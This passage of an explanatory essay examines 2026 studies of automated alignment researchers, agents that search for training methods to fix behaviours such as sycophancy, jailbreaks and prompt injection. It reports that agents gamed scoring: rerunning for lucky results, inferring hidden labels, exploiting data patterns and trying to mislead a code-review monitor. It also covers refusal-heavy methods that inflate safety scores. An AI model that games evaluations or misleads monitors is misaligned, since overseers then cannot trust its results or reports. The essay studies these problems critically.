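Scientists also misjudge evidence, but their fields often recover because later work exposes the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues note that this happens more reliably in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. Most importantly, they argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this process, because a laboratory that accepts an overly optimistic assessment may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

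This makes the leaderboard record too optimistic a guide for alignment research. Machine-learning researchers could check ImageNet by rebuilding its test set. If the rankings had not held up, the field would have lost some years of work and then chosen a better test. The faults in SWE-bench Verified mostly led to wasted effort and inflated claims. The field could recover from many benchmark errors, and researchers learned which scores to trust partly by making those errors.

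An equally decisive test of an alignment assessment would require giving the system a real opportunity to do serious harm. Until then, a laboratory might see the same clean results whether its assessment is sound or flawed.

The plan Bowkis and colleagues examine also repeats this step. Each generation of AI helps assess the next, which then joins the research. If each assessment had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a misaligned system, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations would be about 40 per cent. The real risk could be higher, because a misaligned system would then help assess its successor.

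Bowkis and colleagues give arguments for this failure but do not demonstrate it, and some feedback does exist. They acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' reasoning reveals their intentions or their actions are obviously deceptive. Laboratories can test methods on weaker systems, deploy new systems gradually and learn from small failures. If dangerous systems reliably fail in small ways first, alignment research could correct itself much as other fields do.

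A system that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm would give no such warning, and the monitors that Ammann recommends might not either. A monitor can detect that a temperature has passed 50 degrees because the model predicted it would stay below that. To detect that a system has stopped being honest, a monitor would need an equally definite prediction of what an honest system does.

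## What have experiments with automated alignment researchers shown?

In 2026, two studies involving Anthropic researchers tested AARs on alignment problems. People chose the problems in both, and the agents tried to do well on scores or automated audits rather than produce proofs. In both studies, the agents outscored human researchers, and some of them looked for ways around the rules.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

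People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) gave AARs a small version of this problem. A weak language model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model eight times its size learns from those labels. In the main task, each example is a pair of chatbot answers, and the label marks one as better. The AARs had to find a training method that makes the stronger model outperform the weak one.

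Wen and colleagues measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. A method that brings the student to 70 per cent recovers half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6 per cent, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4 per cent. If the student ends up worse than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

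Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The agents worked separately but shared their findings and code. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR each time. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably partly due to selection. Nine agents working around the clock can also run far more experiments than two people can in a week, so the comparison reflects the number of attempts as well as the quality of the ideas.

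### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to tune the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. That method relied heavily on the guesses the student made before training, which were much poorer for code.

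They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the technical report, this method had a PGR of 0.78 and was not the winning method, which scored 0.97. However, Anthropic's own summary says the trial used the most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production. Nobody has reported a production trial of the winning method.

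The method in the trial tries to work out which of the teacher's labels are wrong. Suppose that, before training, the student gives answer A an 80 per cent chance of being better than answer B. The teacher prefers B, and the method estimates that the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time on examples like this one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

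so the method now leans towards A, against the teacher. The student trains on these probabilities, the method uses the improved student to estimate the teacher's reliability again, and the cycle repeats once more.

On the production data, the model's initial preferences were too weak for this to work. If the student starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives A a probability of 30 per cent, the same as the teacher's. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of measuring the model's preferences was too crude, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B. One failed trial of one method is weak evidence about the other methods, but it fits their broader finding that the agents' ideas often exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

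### Shortcuts in the weak-to-strong study

Wen and colleagues found several kinds of shortcut, none of which they had predicted.

- Some agents used patterns in the data that happened to go with correct answers.
- Some repeated their training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest results.
- Some inferred hidden labels from the scoring server's replies.
- On the coding task, some ran the programs to find out which were correct, without learning anything from the teacher.

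The researchers had tried to remove such patterns. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that difficulty did not predict the label. The agents found other patterns to exploit. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that did this. The team also used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to game, and kept mathematics and coding to test whether ideas transferred.

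Some of the shortcuts, which exploited patterns in the data, still did well on out-of-distribution examples (ones that differ from those used in the search) in both mathematics and coding. A held-out test can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new examples. In the coding task, the new examples were harder problems from the same collection, so a pattern running through the whole collection would help on both sets.

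Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks. The server returned full scores, which revealed more per submission than one-bit feedback would have.

People could still understand the winning methods. Wen and colleagues say that checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have. This supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for research with a measurable outcome. But Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

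### Ten failures and a set of defences

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AARs a wider range of problems and made cheating harder. The agents had to find training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters).

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
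| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when the wording is designed to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
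| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Before each experiment, an agent read a shared survey of published methods and a leaderboard of earlier results, then wrote a short paper describing its next method. The system locked the paper before training began, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

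The first defence was to score each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the safety gap (the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect one) the method closed. If training raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, it closed half of the gap. They combined these shares with a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers), so an agent could not do well by exploiting a single weak benchmark. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 per cent on a third would have an ordinary average of about 60 per cent but a geometric mean of about 20 per cent. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

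Each failure also had a hidden benchmark that tested the same behaviour in a different setting. For prompt injection, the visible benchmarks used ordinary text tasks, while the hidden one gave the model tools. The files for the hidden benchmarks belonged to a separate operating-system account, so the agents could not read them.

An AI monitor reviewed each method's code before the code ran and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the agent's paper. The evaluator scored only code that had passed, and any later edit cancelled the approval.

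The last defence was Petri, the open-source auditing tool that Anthropic also used in its sabotage test. An auditor model reads a description of the failure, invents a scenario that might bring it out, and talks with the target model for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. In the jailbreak audit, a clear refusal rates 1 and concrete help with the harmful request rates 8 or more. Because the scenarios are new, an agent can't prepare for a fixed list of questions. But Claude models did the research, code review, auditing and judging, so a fault that they tend to overlook could pass every stage.

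### Better scores, and a comparison with people

The agents improved all ten behaviours. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the safety gap, depending on the behaviour. For each behaviour, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

Chen and colleagues then used hidden-benchmark scores to choose one leading method for each failure, and tested those methods further. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they improved Petri ratings for almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri ratings are the stronger evidence because nobody had used them to choose the methods.

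For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, so luck also inflates their result. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that training had not damaged the model's general abilities, though a second attempt might have fixed some of those ideas.

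The headline figures for deception exaggerate the difference between the agents and people. Anthropic says that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20. The 85 per cent is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20 per cent is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20 per cent. The best agent method and the best human proposal were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas as often as the agents did.

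The agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Even if the humans had better ideas on average, a laboratory could afford to test many more of the agents' ideas.

### How much cheating got through?

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and looked for cheating. It confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. Agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score in 26 cases, built training data to imitate a benchmark in 10, and tried to mislead the code reviewer in 8. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues chose none of the 39 for their final tests.

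The true rate may be higher. If the monitor caught only half of the attempts, the rate would be nearly 5 per cent. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not reveal them. Chen and colleagues note that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection.

### What happened with only one benchmark

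To test the value of multiple benchmarks, Chen and colleagues let a team of agents working on prompt injection see scores from only one of the usual three. The team's winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two, it closed 2.0 per cent of one gap and widened the other by 11.9 per cent.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked towards different benchmarks. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but its winning method made almost no difference on average to scores on benchmarks the team had not seen. This is Goodhart drift, because scores improved without progress towards the wider goal.

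The jailbreak experiment also showed that a method could score well by making a model refuse more requests of all kinds, even if the model became much less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 28.6 per cent for the accepted ones.

Earlier studies found little adaptive overfitting on leaderboards because better scores usually carried over to new examples of the same task. The single-benchmark methods failed when the task changed, for example to a different style of attack. That failure is closer to the old complaint about what scores measure than to adaptive overfitting. Using several benchmarks helped because they had different criteria for success.

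Even with several benchmarks, the last gains on the leaderboard may have meant little. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points in the ranking. Lower Petri ratings are better.

| Position among methods with a positive score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
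| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. From the middle to the top, the deception rating did not improve, and the prompt injection rating improved by only 0.4 points. The lowest-ranked deception method left the model worse than no training would have, although its benchmark score was positive.

This could be the start of Goodhart drift, with agents still gaining points after the underlying behaviour has stopped improving. But the small models may also have been close to the best they could do, or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect. Eight audited methods are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

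### Searching up to the edge of a gate

The check on general abilities allowed sizeable losses. It used three tests, covering college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if a score fell so far that its error range no longer overlapped with the old score's. Two of the tests had only 200 questions, so their scores were uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, and a method could lose 11 to 13 points on them before being rejected.

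Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods that Chen and colleagues selected, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could have been due to chance, but together they suggest that the training usually did some harm. In the abstract of the original August version, Chen and colleagues claimed that the methods worked while "preserving general capability", which they changed to "largely preserving" in the revised abstract.

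A stricter gate worked in a longer experiment, but the search reached the limit of what it allowed. Twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to improve its Petri ratings on ten kinds of harm. Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but it failed this check, and the best version that passed scored 21.6.

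The winner had also become slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Its average rating for excessive refusal rose from 1.01 to 1.05 on the ten-point scale, the most the rule allowed. Of the 73 versions that failed at least one check, 69 failed this one. A laboratory that didn't measure excessive refusal would probably have chosen the version that scored 48.

### Training a version of Claude Opus 4.8

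Chen and colleagues also tried AARs on a much more capable model. Anthropic gave them an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some but not most of its alignment training. They used Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, as the researcher because laboratories may eventually want current systems to help align stronger successors.

The agent could create training data but not invent new training methods. It had to address all ten failures together, and Chen and colleagues rejected any version that became significantly worse on one of them. They also rejected versions that refused more harmless requests or showed more signs of knowing they were being tested.

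In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap measured by Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure.

This comparison favours the agent. Petri was the target of the search, so it no longer provided an independent test, and the 65 per cent figure was the best of many attempts. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with behaviour that this audit did not measure, such as political bias. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The result is good evidence that an agent can quickly improve a leading model's score on a chosen audit, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest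 of the training.

### Many attempts, few methods

The agents usually settled on one approach to each failure. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an established technique. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer one answer over another, mostly with the same well-known algorithm.

Chen and colleagues tried to broaden the search on jailbreaks by giving each of five agents a different human idea. They measured variety by entropy, which would be 3 bits if the agents used all eight families of methods equally and zero if they used only one. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, about the entropy of using one family 92 per cent of the time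 and another for the rest. The extra ideas did not improve the final scores.

Starting with different ideas helped much more in the weak-to-strong study. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, the agents made faster progress as a group and reached a higher PGR. Without these directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. The two studies used different agents and problems, so comparing them can't show when variety matters.

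A further test suggests the agents may have been missing good methods. Chen and colleagues repeated two searches, this time running a proposal only if an AI judge found it surprising. The winning methods were more novel and matched or beat the original scores. In the Petri audits, the new method for power-seeking was much safer than the original winner, but the new method for sycophancy was worse. Two searches are too few to show whether novelty usually helps, but the power-seeking result shows that a popular approach can win on the leaderboard even when a safer one exists.

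This is some of the most direct evidence that automated research can narrow, and the narrowing happened within two days. Scoring may not have been the only cause, because the agents read the same survey of published work and the 30-minute limit made some techniques impractical, especially reinforcement learning. The agents also changed course when something else worked better, switching to another kind of training about halfway through their work on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty. Only their methods narrowed, since they had no say in which failures to study.

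### Did the stronger gates make the difference?

The ten-failure study had better defences, but it differed from the weak-to-strong study in many other ways.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What agents submitted | Predictions for test examples | A trained model |
| Main score | PGR on one task | Geometric mean over three to five benchmarks |
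| Tests outside the search | New tasks and one production trial | Hidden benchmarks, Petri and larger models |
| Cheating found | Several kinds, with no overall rate | 39 of 1,601 methods |

Some of the improvement very probably came from the design. An agent that submits a trained model and never sees the test questions can't adjust its answers to individual questions, which some agents did in the weak-to-strong study. The hidden benchmarks and Petri also provide better evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour. Agents could still resubmit a method to get a luckier score, and this became the most common form of cheating.

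The studies can't show how much each defence contributed. Only the use of several benchmarks was tested directly, in the experiments that removed most of them. Chen and colleagues did not repeat their study without the code review, for example, so nobody knows how many agents would have used benchmark data without it. The newer Claude model may also have been more or less inclined to cheat than the older one. It isn't clear that cheating became rarer, because Wen and colleagues did not report a rate.

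No independent group seems to have published a replication of either study by autumn 2026, although the code for both is public. The main corrections so far come from Chen and colleagues. Besides changing the abstract, they replaced "reliably" in their title with a reference to "well-characterized" failures. In the original version, on Anthropic's blog, they wrote that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, "not a fallible human". In the revision, they dropped "objective" and wrote only that researchers specify the benchmarks or evaluations in advance.

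### Who decided what to measure?

People made the most important decisions before the agents started. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, then inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each benchmark by hand to check that it measured the right behaviour. They also required the model's starting score to leave room for improvement. The agents therefore never faced the kind of fuzzy task that Bowkis and colleagues consider hardest to supervise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with no score to improve.

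Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could take over evaluation design too. They asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for AI research agents and revise them over ten rounds. AI solvers attempted each version, and AI judges checked whether its tasks were valid and useful.

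Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark that was too easy to be informative. Muse Spark scored 90 out of 100 on it, and Claude Opus 5, which took no part in creating it, scored 98. In another run, a person gave the agent a one-sentence request for a benchmark on whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. Muse Spark still scored 84.4. When people supplied detailed instructions and selected the source material, Muse Spark's score fell to 43.5, and Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9.

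People made smaller improvements to a second benchmark, which tested whether AI systems could avoid proposing research ideas that had already failed. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 on the version with brief directions and 84.4 on the version with detailed ones.

The study included only one run without human direction, and the agent chose a different subject in it, so the subject may explain part of the difference. The detailed instructions also came with better sources, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. In a cleaner comparison, Li and colleagues split one run into two branches after five rounds, keeping the agent, subject and sources the same. The branch that received further human advice produced the harder benchmark.

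A difficult benchmark is not necessarily a good one, because a low score can mean that the tasks are broken. The judges meant to catch broken tasks ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the tasks. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve, but their results suggest that, for now, people contribute most by deciding in detail what to measure and how. This is also the part of the work that people did in both AAR studies.
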